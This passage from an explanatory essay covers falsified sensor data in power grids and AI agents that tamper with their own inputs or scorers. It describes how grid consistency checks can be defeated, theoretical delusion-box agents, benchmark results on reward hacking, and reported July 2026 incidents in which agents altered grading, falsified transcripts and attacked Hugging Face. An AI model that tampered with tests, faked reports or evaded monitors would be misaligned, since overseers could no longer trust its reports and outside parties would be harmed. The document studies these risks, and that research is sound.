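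To test the idea, Xiao and Weng trained a neural network on past readings and gave it the general form of the power-flow equations, but not the properties of the particular grid. In simulations on all six test grids, the network's false readings passed both the standard residual test and a learned version of it more often than the tests were set to pass honest readings. Xiao and Weng also give a formal guarantee, but it assumes the network reproduces honest readings perfectly, so the simulations are better evidence of what an imperfect network can do.

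### What newer detectors add

Newer detectors therefore look for other signs of falsification. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier statistical methods often missed false data with the same distribution as past readings, including replayed readings. Researchers have since tried to detect false data using the grid's history, its layout and the random noise in its meters.

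*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) compares two detectors that examine the estimated state instead of the residual. The first predicts the next state from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. An attacker can defeat it by shifting the estimate slowly, because the predicted trend adapts. The second detector learns which states occur in normal operation and flags any estimate that doesn't resemble them, even if the shift was slow.

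In a 118-bus grid, with both detectors set to a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the second detector caught every attack that shifted a voltage angle by at least 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48% of attacks, while the first caught 14%. An attacker who keeps the false state within the normal range can still evade the second detector.

Hoque and colleagues also looked for attacks in recorded network traffic. Their detector caught 87% to 98% of the attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed values inside otherwise normal messages. The pattern of messages gives little information about whether the values in them are true.

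Some false readings can be detected because they fit too well. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) examines three attacks that replace the real readings with the output of a neural network. These networks can learn how the readings depend on each other, but tend to leave out the meters' random noise. Under these attacks, the typical squared residual was 4 to 44 times smaller than normal.

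The standard test flags only large residuals and caught at most 5% of these attacks. A test that also flagged unusually small residuals caught 89% to 99%, with about 4% false alarms. It caught only 70% to 88% when the meter noise did not have the usual bell-shaped, independent form.

However, this test does not detect the original attack, because an attacker who adds *Hc* to the real readings preserves their noise, so the residual is neither too large nor too small. Liu, Wu and Liu also left out attackers who know about the test and add realistic noise to their false readings.

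Other detectors learn to recognise attacks from examples. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes neural networks that use the grid's layout and outperform earlier detectors on grids with up to 300 buses. According to the review, their resistance to attackers who adapt to them is an open problem. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) adds that learned detectors can do poorly on unfamiliar attacks and operating conditions.

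Liu, Wu and Liu trained three types of classifier on the original attack, and all three detected it almost perfectly. On the newer attacks, one type failed completely, another failed on four of the six combinations of attack and grid, and the third succeeded only partly.

Published accuracy figures can also be too high because researchers often shuffle their data before dividing them into training and test sets, so a detector may train on moments just before and after those in its test set. When Hoque and colleagues kept the data in time order, their detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

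In the most demanding recent comparison, *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks against ten learned detectors on the 300-bus grid. Their own attack assumed an attacker who had readings from the targeted sensors but no model of the grid and no access to the detectors. It evaded the learned detectors 84% of the time on average, across scenarios in which the attacker controlled from 10% to all of the sensors. The attacks also gave the control centre a substantially wrong picture of where demand was.

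### When the falsifier has the better model

A consistency check detects only false data that disagrees with the check's model, so its value depends on the checker having information that the falsifier lacks. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that if a learned attack and a learned detector rely on the same measurements, neither has an advantage and detection becomes unreliable. It therefore gives the detector the layout of the grid, which the attacker is assumed not to have.

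That remedy would not help if the falsifier were the AI that runs the grid. Suppose this AI earns a high score whenever the estimated load on every line is within its safe limit, and one line is overloaded. The AI could reroute power, or it could choose a *c* that makes the load appear safe and add *Hc* to the readings. An outsider might need days of recordings to work out the pattern, but the AI would already have *H*, the current estimate and probably the threshold, because it needs them to run the grid.

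A capable AI might also understand the grid better than the people who check its work. *H* only approximates the grid, so true readings sometimes disagree with it, for example when a line's properties differ from those on file. An AI that knew both the real grid and the checker's model could produce false readings that fit the model better than the true readings do. A small residual would then be poor evidence that the readings were true.

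However much a falsifier knows, they still need access to enough meters. Kim and colleagues cite a result showing that, in the linear model, an undetectable error is possible only if the meters outside the falsifier's control cannot determine the state. In the small example, someone who controls only the first meter cannot succeed, because the second and third readings still give *x*₂ = 3 and *x*₁ = 5 − 3 = 2. Guards and locked substations help keep enough meters out of an outsider's reach, but an AI inside the control centre may be able to change all 1,122 readings in one place after they arrive.

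## Why an agent might falsify its own inputs

An AI that runs a power grid may be able to change every reading it receives, but it would need a reason to do so. Theorists have looked for that reason by studying idealised agents that always choose the best action for a given goal. From their results, we can infer what a very capable agent would do if it had that goal, but not whether training produces AIs with such goals, which is more disputed.

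### The delusion box

Most theories of reinforcement learning assume that an agent can affect its observations only by acting on the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) drops this assumption. In its model, every observation reaches the agent through a *delusion box*, which the agent can program. The box represents any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs, such as a bug in a receiver or a picture in front of a lens.

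At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program *d* for the box. The world produces a true observation, *oᵉ*, and the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*oᵉ*)

At first, *d* passes everything on unchanged. The delivery van's AI could replace *d* with a program that always outputs the coordinates of the address, so the van would appear to be there wherever it actually was.

Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for studying what an agent with unlimited reasoning power would do. The agents don't know at the start that there is a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that they have explored enough to consider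 its existence likely.

### Four agents with different goals

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they maximise and how they weigh the future:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it makes the box output | Does it use the box constantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in its observations | The highest possible reward | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Early arrival at observations that count as success | The shortest series of observations that counts as success | Yes |
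| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | A sequence it can easily predict | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Nothing that helps it | No |

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it too judges success by its observations. In Ring and Orseau's model, the value of success halves with each step of delay. Suppose the agent needs five steps to do the task but only two to fake the observations, using a box that may not exist. It will try the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than one in eight.

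The prediction-seeking agent makes errors when it predicts the real world. It can avoid nearly all of them by replacing its observations with something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to get observations that distinguish between possible worlds. It already knows what its own program will output, so a faked observation can at most confirm that the box exists. To learn anything else about the world, it has to let true observations through, so it may use the box occasionally but not constantly.

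Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent AI. But an agent whose only goal is to learn has no particular reason to do other tasks, such as delivering parcels. Early versions also favored random noise. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated simplified versions of these agents in a small grid, with a tile that emitted random signals next to the starting point. Two knowledge-seeking agents stayed with the tile and stopped exploring, because they valued unpredictable observations and the tile kept producing them.

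Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had already designed a knowledge-seeking agent that does not treat noise as information, because it values an observation by how much the observation changes its beliefs. In Aslanides's simulation, this agent ignored the noisy tile and explored normally.

### How sure the agent has to be

The reward-seeking agent can lose reward by trying to use a box that doesn't exist. Ring and Orseau calculated how confident the agent must be that the box exists to guarantee that using it is the better choice.

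Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the reward it expects per step without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box yields a reward of 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward from trying is at least *p*.

If the agent doesn't try, it gets *r* in the case where the box exists. For the case where there is no box, Ring and Orseau make the assumption most favourable to honest work, which is that it earns the maximum of 1. Honest work is then worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent will use the box when

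*p* > *pr* + 1 − *p*

which simplifies to

*p* > 1/(2 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. It is 0.5 for an agent that expects no reward from honest work and about 0.91 for one that expects a reward of 0.9. A higher reward for honest work therefore delays tampering, but rules it out only if that reward is the maximum.

The threshold may be lower. If honest work earns a reward of 0.6 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt earns nothing, the agent should use the box once *p* exceeds 0.6. An agent that can make one attempt and then return to work risks even less.

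Aslanides also simulated a reward-seeking agent that had such an opportunity. The agent was searching a grid for a dispenser that gives 100 points, but one tile would let it replace all its rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶. It searched normally until that tile came within the six steps it could plan ahead, then went straight there. Afterwards every action earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful. The simulation illustrates the argument but is not independent evidence for it, because Aslanides programmed the agent to maximise the rewards it received.

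### After the agent has tampered

An agent that already receives the maximum reward may not be harmless, because it can still lose that reward if somebody repairs the receiver or switches it off.

Ring and Orseau examined this in a second model, in which the world can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to zero. The original agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step as long as nothing replaces it, so its best strategy is exactly the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

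The reward-seeking agent is well equipped for this because it only has to falsify the reward and can leave its other observations intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see of the world, so they can no longer see danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before it uses the box.

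### From action to reward

The delusion box gives the agent complete control of its inputs. Everitt and colleagues study the more ordinary case of an agent that can interfere with its sensors to some extent. They draw decision problems as *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what can affect what. In the van's diagram, two chains of arrows lead from its action to its reward:

- **Driving:** action → position *s* → reading *o* → reward
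- **Tampering:** action → condition of the channel *θ* → reading *o* → reward

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its reward. An agent can have such a goal only for things that lie on a chain of causal arrows from its action to its reward. The condition of the channel lies on such a chain, so the agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the channel.

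An arrow in the diagram shows only that an influence is possible, so the diagram cannot prove that tampering would help the agent. The receiver might have no fault that the van can trigger, or triggering it might take longer than driving to the address. If there were no arrow from action to channel, however, we could conclude that the agent had no goal of tampering with the channel.

Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid in which tampering does increase the agent's reward. The agent's task is to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. It sees only four tiles above and to the right of itself, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in part of its view. The fake moves with the agent, like a small picture taped to its camera lens.

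The agent earns the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function works as written, but it counts pictures of diamonds on the lens as real diamonds on the floor.

In another version of the grid, the agent can tamper with the reward function. Two settings determine whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose points, and the agent can switch each setting by stepping on it. The settings initially reward rocks by mistake, and visiting the user would correct them. An agent that maximises its reward makes both objects earn points and then collects both. Its observations stay accurate, but the rule that scores them is now wrong.

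Tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs require different checks. A reward function is a program, so engineers can give it any input and see the score. They cannot test a sensor as thoroughly, because they would have to put the world into every relevant state. Protecting the program also does not stop fake diamonds, since an untouched reward function will count them too.

### When the agent needs the same sensor

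In the fake-diamond grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera, so every fake diamond also hides part of the agent's own view, which it may need to navigate. Everitt and colleagues credit Ring and Orseau with pointing out that sharing observations weakens the incentive to tamper. In the diagram, the reading affects later rewards through both the reward function and the agent's next action, so a false reading can reduce the agent's future reward.

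If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera without blocking its own view. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate observations for the agent and the reward function make the overall incentive to tamper stronger. For example, a delivery van that navigates and earns points with the same receiver cannot easily make its next delivery after corrupting it. If a second receiver determines its points, the van can corrupt that one and still use the first to navigate.

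Using the same sensor to guide an agent and to score it discourages tampering only while the agent needs accurate readings. A van on its last delivery of the day has little need to know its true position once it appears to have arrived. An AI may also be able to separate the readings it uses from the ones it is scored on. The AI in the control centre could save the true meter readings for itself and send false ones to the scoring program.

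### What the reward refers to

The agents in these models know what they are maximising, but the idealised agent that Cohen and colleagues analysed has to infer this from its rewards. Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

In a thought experiment, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that is always a correct measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the screen, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The designers therefore no longer have the problem of measuring what they care about.

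The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the screen, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Both fit every reward equally well as long as nothing comes between the camera and the screen.

The agent could test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the screen shows 0.4. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, but the agent would receive 1. It would then conclude that its reward depends on the number the camera records, and that the way to earn reward is to control the camera's view.

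The designers might try to prevent this by covering the camera themselves during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The agent could still conclude that the reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. The correction reaches the agent as a signal, so a hypothesis about signals can always accommodate it. But each exception makes the hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether designers could make it too complicated for the agent to consider plausible.

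The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
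6. It can defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The first four assumptions lead to the test with the paper, and the last two to a much worse outcome. People would soon switch off an agent that merely covered its camera, so an agent that plans far ahead would need to prevent them from interfering. Cohen argues that it would keep strengthening its position indefinitely, because reducing the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million still increases its expected reward.

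The first assumption has some theoretical support. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to generalise to tasks with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their theorem doesn't show that this model includes the source of the agent's reward.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on the task. Winning is a very simple explanation for a chess program's rewards. The hypothesis that the program is running on a computer on Earth and could get the reward by interfering with that computer is far more complicated, and the program could hardly test it by making chess moves. But an AI that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work can form a hypothesis about its own camera with little added complexity. Nobody knows how to calculate in advance which hypothesis a particular neural network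 would favour.

Designers can also try to make one of the assumptions false. For instance, if an agent cares only about its next few rewards, even a test that sacrifices little reward may not be worthwhile.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Cohen's argument assumes that the agent tries to maximise its reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning usually won't produce such an agent. In common training methods, the reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust a neural network. A high reward makes the choices that led to it more likely in similar situations. The network doesn't have to pursue or even represent that number.

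Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It has never acted to get the button pressed, so this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button itself. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

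Turner agrees with Ring and Orseau that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but questions whether real training produces anything like AIXI. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the strategy with the highest reward, but only if the agent explores very widely. A real robot could not explore that widely, because trying every possible action would soon destroy it.

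Turner argues that training systems to earn high rewards need not make them pursue reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without making it people's main goal. Training also selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. If reaching the only red object in a room earns the reward, a system that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward.

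Cohen considers evolution a poor comparison, because it is slow and can test a trait only on real lives. Evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can test strategies in imagined situations, so it should much more quickly eliminate those that earn less reward.

Cohen also argues that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal while acting. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to find out what counts as success in each one. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. The dispute is partly about words, since Cohen would say a chess program "believes" reward comes from winning, while others would say it simply wants to win.

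Turner later limited the objection to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the world. A system that instead predicts the reward of each option and chooses the highest is designed to pursue predicted reward. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* points out that learning from a measure of success and acting to reach a goal are separate processes. A system whose training has ended only acts, but one that keeps learning during use does both at the same time.

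Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, that a system would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become its main goal. Language models have already learned the concept from text when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner gives the pursuit of reward a higher probability than in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

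Even if Turner is right, a system can have a reason to falsify its inputs without caring about reward. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it uses the delusion box because its goal is about what it observes. Similarly, a coding AI that aims to make all the tests pass could rewrite the tests without caring about the reward used in its training. A commenter on Turner's later essay suggests that some language models try to "solve the task", but that their idea of the task is closer to what training rewarded than to what people intended.

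Turner's point about red objects applies to the van too, because its past deliveries rewarded both possible goals equally. The goal it learned depends on details of the network and its training that this theory does not describe. To find out, we have to see what trained systems do when they can get the right reading without doing the task.

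## Tampering seen in trained AI systems

Trained AI systems have falsified the evidence that people use to judge them, though they more often exploit weak tests. Africa and Ting mention an early case from 2017, in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) investigated reward tampering in language models. Most of the evidence since then comes from language models that can run programs and edit files, sometimes including the files that determine their score.

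Reports of cheating often mix three kinds of behaviour. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gives an example of each, from tests of language models on programming and data-processing tasks:

- An agent can exploit a weak test. OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain entries. It found a file of precomputed answers that was meant for the grader, and copied them. The answers were correct, so no reading was false.
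- An agent can change the test or its inputs. One agent reasoned that adjusting the number of iterations in a speed test would raise the reported speed-up without making the program much faster.
- An agent can report a false result. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report how well it performed. It saw that the checking program never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty file with invented but plausible figures.

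A false report misleads whoever relies on it, and it is also self-tampering if it feeds into the agent's own reward. In ordinary use there may be no scoring program. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking an OpenAI coding agent which code change had introduced a bug, then asking for a video as proof. The agent made a convincing video in which the bug appeared after the change it had named. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had staged the recording in an artificial environment.

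### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting studied the most direct link between a false report and a reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines its reward |
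|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from letting the grade determine the reward.

On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The models also overrated their summaries when the grade had no effect. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 in the Honest condition and 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, so the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. Some of the rest may come from the accuracy measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text and can give a good summary a low score.

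Grade inflation was smaller on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. It was about 0.20 for film reviews in the Selfgrade condition, and close to zero or negative in the Honest condition. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and falsify its score at the same time.

The models didn't need to understand any of this, because higher grades earned more reward, so training made them more likely. The experiment is good evidence that training will produce false reports if it rewards them directly. It is weak evidence about whether an agent would look for a way to change its score, because the designers had given these models direct control of their scores.

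### How often agents change the test

Thaman's benchmark is closer to that situation. It gave 13 models tasks they could solve either honestly or by using shortcuts available in the workspace. The instructions didn't mention evaluation or cheating, and a program searched the logs of each run for exploits. The share of runs with at least one exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

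Only 19% of the exploits were tampering, which Thaman defines as modifying code or settings that affect the evaluation. Another 31% involved skipping required steps or faking their results, and 24% involved using leaked answers. Tampering therefore occurred in roughly one run in a hundred across all models. This estimate may be too high, since any write to the task's own folder counts as attempted tampering under the rules, and some of those writes may have been careless.

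Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text-based games, so that a program could detect exactly when an agent used one. They tested 12 models, each of which played five sets of three consecutive games in every environment:

| Planted opportunity | Average share of sets in which models used it | What the agent alters |
|---|---|---|
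| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% | Nothing |
| A bug in the game's rules | 34.8% | Nothing, since the rules are already faulty |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | Nothing |
| A file that adds text to the opponent's inputs | 3.8% | The opponent's inputs |

None of these actions falsifies the agent's own readings. Editing the opponent's inputs is a case of outside sensor spoofing in which the outsider is an AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro edited its opponent's inputs in 31.4% of sets, and no other model did so in more than 5.7%.

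Some of the hacks may not have been deliberate cheating. The prompts gave the rules of the game but did not say whether the agent could open other files, and opening the solution file counted as a hack even if the agent was only exploring. Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking in a separate experiment with five models. Hacking rates fell but did not reach zero, so unclear permission explains only part of the behaviour.

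In both benchmarks, models cheated more on harder tasks. In Thaman's benchmark, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models when honest work became harder but the shortcuts stayed the same. It rose from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. This fits Ring and Orseau's result that an agent is more likely to use the delusion box when it expects less from honest work.

The exploit rate also depends on the environment. When Thaman protected the grading files, removed stray answers and verified intermediate steps, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. Thaman argues that the unprotected version resembled common practice and was not artificially weak.

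### The July 2026 incidents

The most extensive attempts at self-tampering on record took place at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw in each task. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a *flag*. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities.

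The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning for the investigation.

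OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the agents were trying to steal solutions. That explanation changed in August, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. METR found that the agents already had a way to cheat, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw.

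Many of the agents therefore tried to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate. METR describes three approaches: replacing the target software with a version that could be broken into through the intended flaw, altering the transcripts and logs, and altering the grading process. All three were attempts to change the test or its inputs, whereas submitting a generated flag would have exploited a weak test. As far as METR could tell, the extra check the agents were trying to defeat did not exist.

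The agents had limited success. OpenAI reports that one agent got a doctored copy of a target program into the store that supplied software to the evaluations, but found no evidence that any evaluation ran it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read.

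OpenAI also reports that on 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure by using material that earlier agents had left behind. An agent with this access might be able to change how it is evaluated.

The 7% comes from METR's transcripts of agents that had used the message board, so it is not the rate for all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. METR also had to use AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material.

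The tasks gave the agents an incentive to cheat. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model and that some of them may be impossible. The unsolved tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in its products. According to MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026), METR gave a similar caution in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, that prompts, the wording of instructions and the software around a model can all affect how much cheating an evaluator detects.

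We can't tell from these cases how common tampering is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

### Learning how the scorer works

METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Learning this is not self-tampering in itself. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, it improves the agent's knowledge of *θ*, the condition of the channel, but does not change *θ*. An honest agent may also need to know the criteria to meet them. The agents' break-in was a serious offence against Hugging Face, but it did not by itself make any reading false.

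However, this knowledge often makes tampering possible. Someone who wants to falsify a power grid's readings must first learn which errors its consistency check will miss, and the OpenAI agents aimed to learn which transcripts the scorer would accept. Some planned to set "trip-wires" that would reveal information about the scorer after an agent submitted its answer. We should therefore treat unauthorised study of the scorer as a warning sign of self-tampering, but count it as tampering only when the agent changes a reading or how the scorer handles that reading.

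### A goal or a habit

An agent that changes a test may be pursuing a high reward, or it may be repeating something that training happened to reward. OpenAI found examples of training rewarding such behaviour in the models behind the July incidents. One agent had to recreate a hidden program, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post whose "updated" time showed a specified value. Its interface had no way to set the time, so it took control of the machine and changed the time there. Both agents received a positive reward, and this kind of behaviour became more common during training.

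The second case is hard to classify. The instruction was literally about what the timestamp should show, so the agent arguably followed it, but by unacceptable means.

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models also suggests that training matters. The models share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and DeepSeek-V3's mostly did not. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. The rest of their later training differed too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that its researchers could not elicit high rates of cheating in any training run they could feasibly study. Many of the apparent hacks were honest but faulty programs that passed inadequate tests.

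Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026) point out that a model can cheat from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering what earns reward. To measure whether a model considers reward, they changed its beliefs about the grader.

The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader rewarded one way of writing a loop in Python and that OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If the model tries to satisfy the grader, each copy should write loops the way it learned the grader prefers. If the model has a fixed habit, both copies should write them the same way.

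Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The pattern also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The late version's choice depended strongly on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than the early version's did.

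This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's objection, that training to earn reward won't make a system care about reward. But it comes from one training run of an older model, and none of these tests let the model alter its own grader. The method also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

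A similar experiment could examine tampering directly. Researchers would take an agent that edits its tests and train two copies to hold opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards a pass obtained that way. They would then block the familiar way of editing the tests, leave an unfamiliar one open, and see whether the agent finds it. The likely explanations predict different results:

| Why the agent tampers | If it believes that tampering earns reward | If it believes that tampering earns nothing | If the familiar method is blocked |
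|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | Tampers | Tampers | Usually stops |
| Goal of high reward | Tampers | Stops | Looks for another method |
| Goal of making the tests pass | Tampers | Tampers | Looks for another method |

By this standard, the July agents' cheating was more than a narrow habit. When they believed that one cheat would fail, they developed others, and they spent days trying to defeat a check that they wrongly believed the scorer used. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers rather than the automated graders.

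The agents' goal is less clear, because a passing score and a high reward were equivalent in these tasks. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent that wants only its own reward. But some of those agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an illegitimate flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

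Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. The models' written reasoning may not show which motive they have. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that speculated so much about what its testers wanted it to think that its reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

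## How the two threats differ, and cases in between

The July agents' motives matter to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, but a false log entry misleads its reader just as much whether an agent, an outsider or a bug produced it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) bases its theory of false rewards on this point and leaves out where the falsehood comes from.

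### The case for one problem

The theory extends the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which describes a decision problem as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how each action changes the state. Each state normally has one reward. In a *corrupt reward MDP* it has two: the true reward *R*(*s*), which reflects what the designers want, and the reward the agent observes,

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*(*s*, *R*(*s*))

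The *corruption function* *C* turns the true reward into the observed one. Where the channel works properly, *C* returns the true reward unchanged. In one of the article's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so *C* returns the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

*C* doesn't specify what caused the error, so it can represent a faulty sensor, a misunderstood supervisor, or an agent that hijacks its own reward. Everitt and colleagues call the source of the corruption "unimportant" in this model, so a technique that works in the model should work against any source. One such technique is quantilisation, where the agent picks at random among good options instead of always taking the one that looks best.

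They measure an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best agent that knows from the start which readings are false. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret in any possible world. According to their "no free lunch" theorem, if the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

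*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) illustrates the theorem with a game in which exactly one of two buttons earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round, so further play cannot show which is correct.

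Suppose ten rounds remain. A player who always presses the button with the better reports earns 10 points if the scorekeeper is honest and none if the scorekeeper is lying. A player who alternates earns 5 either way. The two totals add up to 10 for any strategy, so every player misses at least 5 points in at least one of the two cases, and the worst possible player misses all 10.

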